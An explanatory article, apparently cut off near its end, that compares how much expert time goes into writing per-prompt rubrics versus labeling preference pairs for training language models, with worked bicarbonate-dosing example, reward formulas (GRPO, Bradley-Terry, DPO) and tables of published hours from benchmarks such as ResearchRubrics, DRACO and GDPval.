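# Expert Time in AI Training: Writing Rubrics for Each Prompt or Labeling Preferences

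## Rubrics and preference labels as training signals

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a great deal of text. Developers then train it further on feedback about its answers, often with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt (a question or task) and produces several answers. Each answer gets a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, each answer a sampled response, and the score the reward.

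For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards from automatic checks alone. According to the paper's supplement, the data for the DeepSeek-R1 models include 26,000 mathematics questions. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 if it did not. The team scored programming problems the same way, using hidden test cases. They left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

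Much of what people ask a doctor, a lawyer or a scientist has no such check. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of these open-ended tasks: no program can verify overall quality, a good response has to meet several requirements at once, and many different responses can be valid. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that a single right-or-wrong verdict can't show that a response satisfies one part of a request and fails another. The DeepSeek team ran into this limit with R1-Zero, which did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. The team also found that having a model compare a response with a known answer worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but generalized poorly to long-form writing.

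*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, gives an example from medicine. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is too acidic. His pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct, multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq over the four hours because rapid correction can be harmful. A program searching for "150" would accept a lucky guess and reject a careful response that proposed 140 and a repeat blood test.

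Someone with medical training has to set the standard for a good response to a medical question, and such people are scarce. A qualified specialist can spend an expert hour (one hour of working time, including review) either writing down what a good response to the question must contain or comparing pairs of responses and picking the better one.

### From a rubric to a policy update

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. Each criterion is a statement that a reader can check against a response, with a weight for its importance. The table shows the rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print for the bicarbonate question, with the criteria shortened. GPT-4o drafted it from the reference answer, but a doctor would produce the same kind of list.

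The last two columns score two invented responses. Response A works out 780 mEq, cites the patient's weight and blood values correctly, and recommends giving the full amount within four hours. Response B gives the formula and its result but skips the multiplication and leaves out the blood values. It recommends about 150 mEq, explains why a partial correction comes first, and warns about overcorrection.

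| Criterion | Category | Weight in the printed example | Weight in training | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 4 | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | Important | 3 | 0.7 | not met | not met |
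| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 2 | 0.3 | not met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 if missing | 0.9 if present | not met | met |

During training the policy produces a group of responses to the prompt, 16 in this case. A second language model, the judge, checks each response against each criterion. A formula then turns the verdicts into one reward:

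$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the sampled response, $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight puts rubrics with 7 and 20 criteria on the same scale. With the training weights, response A earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, and response B earns 3.6 out of 5.3, or 0.68.

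The two weight columns differ because, for training, Gunjal and colleagues gave every criterion in a category the same weight and phrased the pitfalls positively, so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. In the printed example, the seven weights, including the −1, add up to 21, so a response that met all the positive criteria and avoided the pitfall would score 22/21. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) keeps negative weights but divides by the total positive weight only, which caps the reward at 1. Under either version, a rubric with a single correctness criterion gives the same 1-or-0 reward as the mathematics questions.

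Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. They didn't have to choose numerical weights, and this method trained better policies, but a single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

The policy update comes last. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that also trained DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

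$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the advantage with an additional "value" model, usually about as large as the policy, which GRPO doesn't need.

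Group size matters because the advantage is relative. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between their rewards into the same pair of opposite numbers, so GRPO would keep only the ranking of A and B. With 16, it would also keep the relative spacing of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than training against a reward model does.

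A policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *QUBRIC* that carelessly narrowing a vague question can introduce made-up references that no model could verify, so every response fails. Tian and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the policy has improved until every response meets a criterion, and that criterion no longer separates good responses from bad ones. Even when a reward is useful, *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric* points out, the same advantage applies to every token (word or word fragment) of a response, so the sentence that stated the safe dose gets no more credit than the sentence before it.

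### From a preference label to a policy update

The same doctor could compare responses A and B to the bicarbonate question and record that B is better. That record, together with the prompt and both responses, is a preference label. It doesn't include how much better B is or why. The doctor may have chosen B for the dose, the warning or both.

Labels become a training signal through a statistical model of choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the usual steps. A model that has already learned from example answers produces two responses to each prompt, a person chooses one, and the researchers assume that the choice follows the Bradley-Terry model:

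$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the same prompt. On the right, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are hidden scores for the quality of the two responses, and $e$ is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for an expert who sometimes picks the worse response, most often when the two are close in quality.

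Developers can now do one of two things with the labels. One is to train a reward model, a network that takes any prompt and response and returns a score. Write $y_w$ for the response that the expert preferred and $y_l$ for the other. Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all labels, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the model already scores the preferred response well above the other and large when it has them the wrong way round. Once trained, the reward model scores fresh responses during reinforcement learning, in the place that the judge and rubric occupy in the other pipeline. A penalty again holds the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to the ones people compared.

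DeepSeek-R1 used both kinds of reward. Its last training stage combined automatically checked tasks with general prompts scored by two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. During that stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics and coding improved only a little. The benchmark measures much the same thing that the helpfulness model rewards, so the increase is weaker evidence of improvement in, say, medical accuracy.

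The other option is DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that reinforcement learning would pursue, a high reward minus a penalty for drift, and noticed that its best possible policy has an exact formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

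Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The remaining terms go into the loss above. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO with a reward model. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks did not require specialists.

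Gunjal and colleagues object that preference-trained reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Both objections come from earlier studies, and the paper's own experiments include no preference-trained reward model to test them.

Rubrics and preference labels can be used with the same training algorithms. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that turn rubric scores into preference pairs and then run DPO. Rubrics can also be useful where a checker already exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, cites work that uses rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions that a check of the final answer would miss. The two routes still differ in whether the expert writes a standard for one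 prompt or compares two responses.

### What counts as a unit of training signal

Comparing an expert hour spent writing rubrics with one spent labeling preferences requires a common unit of training signal. That unit can be defined in at least four ways, and which method ranks higher can depend on the definition.

The simplest unit to count is one scored response. In a setup like that of Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric yields 16 of these each time the prompt comes up, with no further work from the expert. A preference label used in DPO covers only two responses, so the rubric produces far more by this measure. The count isn't informative when the labels train a reward model, because the model can score any number of responses and each score draws on thousands of labels. A scored response may also contribute nothing to training, as when all the responses in a group fail or all succeed.

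Bits of information are a stricter measure. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and only about half a bit if an onlooker could have guessed it with 90% confidence. Seven met-or-not-met verdicts on a single response could carry up to seven bits, but they rarely do, because criteria overlap (a response that recommends 150 mEq will usually explain why) and because the verdicts come from the judge, mistakes included, instead of the expert. The weighted sum then reduces them to one number before training. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls this step an "information bottleneck" and has a judge compare pairs of responses one criterion at a time. Preference labels have an advantage here, since they can reflect a quality that the doctor recognizes on sight but would not have thought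 to list.

A third meaning is accuracy in ranking new responses. Gunjal and colleagues measure it as the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. They built 3,027 pairs from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, by having a language model write worse versions of answers that clinicians had approved. People then screened the worse versions by hand. Deliberately introduced flaws are probably easier to spot than the differences between two ordinary responses from one policy, so this test may overstate a judge's accuracy. A rubric can rank any number of new responses, but only to its own prompt. A reward model can also rank responses to prompts that no expert has seen, though its accuracy falls as those prompts become less like the labeled ones.

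Developers ultimately care about how much the trained policy improves, but this is the hardest result to trace back to the expert's work, because the judge, the algorithm and the starting model all affect it. More accurate ranking also doesn't always lead to a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size rank responses more accurately, yet when a mid-sized judge, Qwen-14B, supplied the rewards, the trained policies scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

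## The time it takes to write a rubric

Any measure of signal per hour requires knowing the hours, and few teams that write rubrics publish them. Most of those that do were building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts for comparing finished systems, rather than training data. Reported times range from 45 minutes to almost 28 hours per rubric. Much of that gap exists because the teams counted different work. One timed a first draft, while others included everything from inventing the question to checking the finished criteria.

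### From a question to a finished rubric

The amount of expert time that goes into the prompt varies a lot. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, started from questions that people had asked Perplexity's "deep research" tool, which searches the web and writes a long report. A language model removed personal details and filled in missing context, and in-house experts looked over the 100 questions in the final set. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked chemists, physicists, financiers and consultants to invent tasks that they might give a junior colleague and that would need a report of several pages. The 70 prompts in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) are more elaborate. Each comes with two to four documents, and many contain deliberate traps, such as inconsistent units or a footnote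 that contradicts the main text.

Preference labeling also needs prompts, so both methods require most of this work, but some of it is specific to rubrics. A doctor can pick the better of two answers to a vague question, but a rubric needs a question precise enough for several experts to agree on what a good answer contains. The DRACO team filtered its questions for this property. For *LifeSearch*, a benchmark of research tasks from work and everyday life, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with requests written by hired crowd workers. Experts then split each request into two to four smaller questions, added requirements where the task was too thin, and rewrote the result as one natural query.

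To draft a rubric for the bicarbonate question, a doctor would next have to work out the dose, decide how far an answer may be from 150 mEq, and break the result into statements that a judge can check one at a time. The handbook for *ARISE-RL*'s (2026) rubric writers sets out the usual standard: each criterion makes a single claim, stands on its own and has an explicit condition for passing.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepResearch Bench II* that a criterion should contain the answer itself. They consider "gave reasons for labor loss" too loose because it doesn't name the reason. They also object to a HealthBench criterion that asks for the common causes of muscle weakness in infants, because a judge who doesn't know the causes can't tell whether the response got them right. Writing the answer into the criterion takes the expert longer but allows a less knowledgeable judge to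 grade the response. LifeSearch follows the same approach in about 40% of its criteria, which name a specific number, event or document, and its experts checked factual requirements against authoritative sources.

Short examples inside a criterion also help the judge slightly. In *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark from Scale AI (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removing the examples from the experts' criteria lowered agreement between the judge and human graders by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

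Setting weights probably adds little time, since the expert has already thought about each criterion. Weighting schemes differ widely. Sharma and colleagues used whole numbers from −5 to 5, reserving 4 and 5 for essential criteria. LifeSearch uses weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In DRACO, most penalties outside medicine lie between −10 and −25, but a dangerous medical recommendation can lose a response 500 points. Li and colleagues used no weights and scored each report by the share of criteria it passed.

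A second expert then reviews the draft and may ask for many changes. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, covering at most 12% of the criteria. The ProfBench reviewers may have been stricter, so its criteria were not necessarily worse to begin with.

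As a last step, some teams test the rubric on real answers. The DRACO team ran Perplexity's own system on each task and returned the task to its author if the system scored above 90%, which they took to mean that the question was too easy or the rubric too lenient. About 45% of tasks went back. Li and colleagues checked for scores that were too low. Their criteria came from published expert reports, so they scored each report against its own rubric and had the language model start again if the report got less than 90% on facts or analysis. LifeSearch's makers checked low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightened the ones that proved too easy.

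### Hours per prompt and per criterion

The table compares the available records. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from published numbers, and the teams reported the unmarked hours themselves.

| Project | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Expert hours | Work that the hours cover | Hours per prompt | Minutes per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | ≈25.7 | over 2,800 | building the whole benchmark | ≈27.7 | ≈65 |
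| LifeSearch | 203 | 19.8 | over 4,500 | building the whole benchmark | ≈22.2 | ≈67 |
| ProfBench | 80 | ≈30.6 | ≈800–1,600 | prompt, rubric and scoring of three responses | 10–20 | ≈20–39 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | ≈71.4 | over 400 | expert review of machine-drafted criteria | ≈3.0 | ≈2.5 |
| DRACO | 100 | 39.3 | ≈75–100 | first draft, with a language model's help | 0.75–1 | ≈1.1–1.5 |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | ≈9.7 | not established | – | – | – |
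| PaperBench | 20 | ≈416 | not established | – | – | – |

The ResearchRubrics and LifeSearch teams both put their totals in their abstracts as a sign of quality. These are round numbers with no breakdown by stage, so they show little more than the scale of the work. In ResearchRubrics, nine people also graded 303 responses by hand, and Sharma and colleagues don't say whether the 2,800 hours include this grading. It came to about 7,800 verdicts, which would take less than 400 hours even at three minutes each, so most of the total must have gone into the prompts and rubrics.

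The ProfBench range is more useful because it is given per task, but it covers the time of the specialist who did the work from start to finish and appears to exclude reviewers' time. The number of criteria, 2,449, is calculated by dividing 7,347 pairs of a response and a criterion by three responses per task.

DRACO has the cleanest measure of drafting time because the prompts already existed. An expert typically needed 45 to 60 minutes and at least six exchanges with a language model to produce a first version. The finished rubric took longer, since 45% of tasks went back to the author after the trial run and another 10% after the final review. If each return happened only once and took as long as the first draft, the average drafting time would be 70 to 93 minutes. A second expert also reviewed every draft, and an in-house specialist and an AI expert did the final check together. If each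 of them spent half an hour per pass, which is a guess, the whole process would take a little over three hours per rubric.

That estimate is close to the three hours per task in DeepResearch Bench II, although the two projects divided the work differently. Li and colleagues had a language model extract the criteria from a report, then had annotators remove the illogical and redundant ones. Specialists then spent 400 hours on review. That figure excludes the annotators' time and the time spent writing the reports, which Li and colleagues put at weeks or months each. The review was quick partly because other experts had already worked out the answers and published them under an open license.

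A rate per criterion is little help by itself in estimating how long rubrics take to write. HealthBench, the set of health conversations from which Gunjal and colleagues built their ranking test, contains 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. At the ResearchRubrics rate, these criteria would have taken about 52,000 hours to write, or 200 per physician. At the DeepResearch Bench II rate, they would have taken about 2,100 hours, or 8 per physician. The first estimate works out to more than ten hours per conversation, which is hard to believe for about ten criteria. The second works out to 25 minutes, which sounds possible for a short exchange but leaves little room for review.

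### Why the figures are so far apart

The longest time per prompt in the table is about 37 times the shortest. The difference in coverage explains part of that gap, but the tasks and working methods also differ.

Longer tasks need more criteria. A question like the bicarbonate one needs seven. Reports in ResearchRubrics averaged 1,800 to 7,500 words, depending on the system that wrote them, and the rubric has to cover what a good report of that length should contain. PaperBench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce published machine-learning research, is an extreme case. By Wang and colleagues' count in *ProfBench*, it has 8,316 graded items for 20 tasks.

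However, the time it takes to write a rubric does not rise in proportion to the number of criteria. DeepResearch Bench II has more than three times as many criteria per prompt as LifeSearch but took a fraction of the hours. An expert has to read the question, look up the facts and settle on an answer before writing the first criterion, and this takes the same time whether the rubric has 10 lines or 70. Splitting one statement into three adds almost no time. Hours per prompt are therefore a safer basis for planning than hours per criterion.

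The time also depends on how many people handle each rubric. In ResearchRubrics, one person proposed a prompt and its criteria, a second sent comments back until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. A ProfBench task could go through several rounds at each of its three stages. If reviewers read everything closely, they have to understand the task almost as well as its author, so a three-person process may take two or three times as much expert time as a single draft.

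Whether experts had help from a language model probably accounts for more of the difference than any of these factors. ResearchRubrics allowed no criteria from a language model, and ProfBench barred language models from every stage. Those two projects took 20 minutes or more per criterion, against less than three where a model supplied a draft or helped to write one. Part of that gap comes from prompt writing, which the slower projects included in their hours. But even if prompts had taken half of the ResearchRubrics hours, the remaining 32 minutes per criterion would still be more than ten times the DeepResearch Bench II figure.

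Sharma and colleagues decided against machine-written drafts because, they argue, people who check a machine's list tend to stay close to it and miss what it left out, an effect known as anchoring. This is plausible, since a missing criterion is harder to notice than a wrong one, but they did not test it by giving the same prompts to experts with and without a draft. Li and colleagues told their reviewers to look for omissions as well as errors. Three hours per task was enough for the reviewers to correct about 70 criteria, but it is much less clear whether it was enough for them to think of the missing ones.

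The word "expert" also has more than one meaning. For Sharma and colleagues, it means someone with a strong background in science or engineering and skill at designing tasks, who worked only in familiar fields. It doesn't mean a specialist for each prompt. The ProfBench writers had a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience, and averaged more than five years of work after their last degree. They were often paid more than the usual hourly rate in their professions. DRACO's 26 experts included doctors and lawyers. An hour in one row of the table may therefore cost several times as much as an hour in another.

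A rate per rubric leaves out the hours experts spend before writing their first rubric or on work that nobody uses. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026) had to pass an examination in their field and then complete a trial task, which a senior specialist reviewed. ProfBench also tested its recruits, and it limited each to five tasks to keep the prompts varied. Its 38 writers produced 80 tasks, so the time taken to find and train each writer was spread over about two rubrics. The OfficeTown records cover 1,051 candidate tasks, of which 406 reached the final benchmark. The time reviewers spent on the other 645 is part of the time it took to produce those 406.

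### Rubrics for training

A benchmark rubric probably gets more checking than a training rubric needs. In a benchmark with 101 prompts, each rubric determines about 1% of a system's score, and other researchers will quote that score for years. A training set has thousands of prompts, so a redundant or slightly misweighted criterion in one rubric should do little harm.

If a criterion in a doctor's rubric gave the wrong bicarbonate dose, the policy would earn a higher reward for that dose each time the prompt came up, and training would teach the error. Fact-checking is therefore the most important review stage to keep.

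The trial run on sample answers has a different purpose in training than it had for the DRACO team, who wanted tasks on which a leading system would still fall short. A policy can learn from an easy task as long as its own responses earn different rewards. Developers could have the judge score one group of responses per prompt and send back to experts only the rubrics that give all the responses about the same reward. Most rubrics would then need no expert time at this stage.

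Meituan, a Chinese technology company, limits people's part in writing rubrics to reviewing the material at specified points. According to its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the company builds each training question and its rubric from a published review article or a prepared set of sources. An automated check then searches the web for other pages that support each factual criterion and marks the criterion "keep", "revise" or "drop". A task passes only if every remaining criterion is marked "keep". Further checks look for duplicate criteria and for answers that have leaked into the question. The report is evidence that the method is workable at scale, but it provides little evidence of how good the rubrics are, because Meituan gives no separate measurement of what these data added to its models.

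For a team that does use experts, the method determines how much work is feasible. Writing rubrics for 1,000 existing prompts would take 750 to 1,000 hours at DRACO's drafting speed, with no review. It would take 3,000 hours at three hours per rubric, with a machine draft and careful correction. At the ResearchRubrics rate, it would take about 27,700 hours, or roughly 14 people working full time for a year, though that rate includes writing the prompts. A rubric for a short clinical question with seven criteria should take less time than one for a 40-criterion research task, perhaps half an hour to an hour including a colleague's check. That is a guess, since none of the five projects with published hours timed questions of that size.

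## The time it takes to label a pair of responses

Choosing the better of two responses takes far less time than writing a rubric. Published times range from 10 seconds to a little over an hour per pair, compared with 45 minutes to almost 28 hours per rubric. The total labeling time can still be large, because teams usually have several people judge the same pair and a general-purpose reward model may need 100,000 labels.

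### What one label involves

To compare responses A and B to the bicarbonate question, a doctor reads the question, works out roughly what the answer should be, reads both responses and checks anything doubtful. Here the checking requires one multiplication and the knowledge that rapid correction is dangerous. A doctor who treats such patients might finish in two or three minutes, though this is a guess. A doctor from another specialty would have to look up the dose first.

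Long documents call for a stricter procedure. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences between machine-written research reports on subjects such as law, business and health. Their 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, first noted what the question asked for. They read each report in full without comparing them, then reread both side by side. They then chose one and wrote one to three sentences giving the main reason. They could not declare a tie, because ties had made the close pairs the noisiest part of the data in a pilot study.

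A hurried annotator is likely to skip checking the responses, but the checking appears to be worth the time. The company Skywork AI tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks and had the same annotators curate extra training pairs in three ways. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. When they also had a language model's notes on the task and the qualities a good answer needed, it reached 72.1. When they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, it reached 74.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, which the team found could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided reading may therefore be noise, but the last gain, of 2.1 points, is too large to explain that way.

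### Minutes per label

The best-measured times come from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon. It timed 32 professional annotators as they compared two replies in a conversation of three to five turns, judging either helpfulness or harmlessness. A judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and the median was 47 to 48 seconds. The texts were easy, since the researchers kept only replies in which at least 60% of the words were on a list of common English words. Many answers about metabolic acidosis might not pass that filter. The researchers also deducted idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which removes breaks but may also remove some reading time.

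Asking for reasons takes much longer than asking only for a choice. The same annotators later watched a replay of each judgment and explained it aloud, which added about five minutes per pair.

For general preference data, Liu and colleagues report that labeling a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. These prices don't apply to specialists. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, five minutes would cost $8.33. The annotators were fast partly because a language model had already checked many of the pairs with objectively right answers. They also discarded pairs they could not decide. For some pairs that required specialist knowledge, the team used language models with search tools because it was not paying for expert annotation. The five-minute maximum is therefore weak evidence of how long a specialist would need on those pairs.

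Labeling a pair takes at least as long as reading both responses. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so reading two reports as long as those in ResearchRubrics once takes 15 minutes to about an hour. The 10 to 15 minutes per pair that Lv and colleagues advised, which includes a second reading, would be enough only for short reports or fast readers.

Professional work takes even longer to compare. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts rank work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents from their own occupations. Each expert received the original request, up to 17 reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and had to justify the ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average, for tasks that take an experienced professional seven hours. An expert who ranks four pieces at once produces six preference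 pairs, so the time per pair may be lower.

For the longest texts, some teams have a language model do most of the comparing. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *SurveyLens*, a benchmark for literature surveys, that published physics surveys average 23,400 words, so reading a pair once takes more than three hours. Gemini 3 Pro made the pairwise choices that set the benchmark's scoring weights, and 30 experts with PhD-level training checked the resulting scores.

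The table compares these times. The last column shows the time for one judgment multiplied by the number of people who judged each pair.

| Material | Source | Time per judgment | Basis | People per pair | Expert time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | He and colleagues | 56–57 seconds (mean) | measured from logs | 3 | ≈3 minutes |
| General preference data | Liu and colleagues | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | range reported by the team | not established | – |
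| Long research reports | Lv and colleagues | 10–15 minutes | prescribed | at least 3 | ≈30–45 minutes |
| Professional work | Patwardhan and colleagues | over 1 hour | average reported by the team | 3 | over 3 hours |

The first two rows describe trained annotators, and the second also includes some of the researchers. Only the last row describes specialists judging work from their own field.

### Repeated labels and disagreement

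Teams repeat labels because experts often disagree. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. In Lv and colleagues' study of research reports, any two annotators agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, so the pairs were close, and agreement on random pairs would probably be higher. Agreement also varied by subject. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

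A simple model shows what disagreement does to the number of labels a team needs. Suppose that one response in every pair really is better and that each expert picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 71% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.82, so about 18% of labels are wrong. Each wrong label cancels a right one, which multiplies the average signal by $2p-1$, here 0.65. Because random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, the team needs $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many labels as it would from experts who never erred. This multiple equals $1/(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate, which is about 1.6 at 81% agreement, 2.4 at 71% and 5 at 60%.

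Under the same model, a majority vote of three experts is right about 92% of the time, which lowers the multiplier from 2.4 to 1.4. But every vote takes three judgments, so the team needs 4.3 judgments to match 2.4 single labels on different pairs. A team with plenty of prompts would do better to give each expert different pairs.

That conclusion depends on the disagreements being random slips, but some are real differences in judgment. In early experiments that they did not pursue, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on contradictory pairs tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format. Repeated labels also show which annotators are unreliable, and each label in a test set needs to be correct. A reasonable compromise would be to label a sample of the training pairs and all of the test pairs more than once.

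Quality control takes much less time than labeling each pair more than once. Before starting, each of Lv and colleagues' annotators labeled 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 80% of them. The practice came to 320 judgments, about 2% of the roughly 17,000 in the finished dataset. Pairs with known answers made up another 5% of each batch, and annotators who scored below 80% on these had to stop and retrain. The lead annotator also audited a random 2% of the finished pairs. In a project with 500 pairs instead of 5,651, the same practice round would equal about a fifth of the labeling.

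Unusable labels may waste more time. He and colleagues let annotators answer "neutral", which they did in 31% of the helpfulness judgments and 44% of the harmlessness judgments. A neutral answer yields no training pair for a standard reward model or for DPO. Counting the time spent on neutral answers, a usable label takes about 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 seconds for harmlessness, instead of just under a minute. Forbidding ties would produce a label every time, but some of the forced choices would be close to random.

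### How many labels a reward model needs

The number of labels needed depends on how varied the prompts are and how many of the labels are right. The clearest recent evidence comes from experiments by Liu and colleagues on an early pool of 16 million preference pairs from public sources. Language models produced most of the responses and many of the labels. Adding 12 million pairs without quality control did not improve on the team's initial reward model. When people and language models first removed or corrected doubtful pairs, scores rose steadily as data were added. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the pool), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

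This is consistent with the calculation about random slips, because extra labels average out independent mistakes, whereas a language model that labels millions of pairs repeats the same mistakes, and more of its labels reinforce them. In a smaller experiment, curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while curation by people raised it by 2.3.

Human labels don't guarantee a good reward model either. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset from NVIDIA, scored 68.2, close to the 68.9 from all the datasets combined. The model trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer2, scored 63.6. Models trained on two sets of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two models' answers, scored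 62.5 and 61.7. The benchmarks cover general chat, coding, mathematics and safety, so the scores are a weak guide to which dataset would be best for medicine or law.

Language models made most of the 290,000 curated labels, guided by examples that people had checked. Human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That fits the team's advice that about 100,000 carefully chosen human labels are enough to train a strong reward model.

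If one person labels each pair, 100,000 labels would take about 1,600 hours at the speed of the short conversations, which is less than a year's work for one person. The same number would take 17,000 to 25,000 hours for pairs of research reports at the prescribed pace. For work like that in GDPval, it would take over 100,000 hours, or more than 50 people working full time for a year. A reward model for a single field might need far fewer labels, but the experiments with public data didn't test that. For long professional documents, most teams can't get enough specialists' labels to train a reward model on those alone, so specialists can label only a small share of the pairs.

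### Sending only the hard pairs to experts

Most pairs in a typical dataset are easy. If one response to the bicarbonate question gives a safe dose and the other is about a different illness, a language model can label the pair. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method from Microsoft Research for finding the pairs that do need a person:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, following written principles and a few examples.
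2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs.
3. It sorts the pairs by how far the score of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one. A large gap means that the label fits the patterns the reward model has learned, so it is probably right. A gap near zero marks a hard pair, and a strongly negative gap suggests a wrong label.
4. The method reverses the most strongly negative labels automatically. People then label pairs from the doubtful region next to them.
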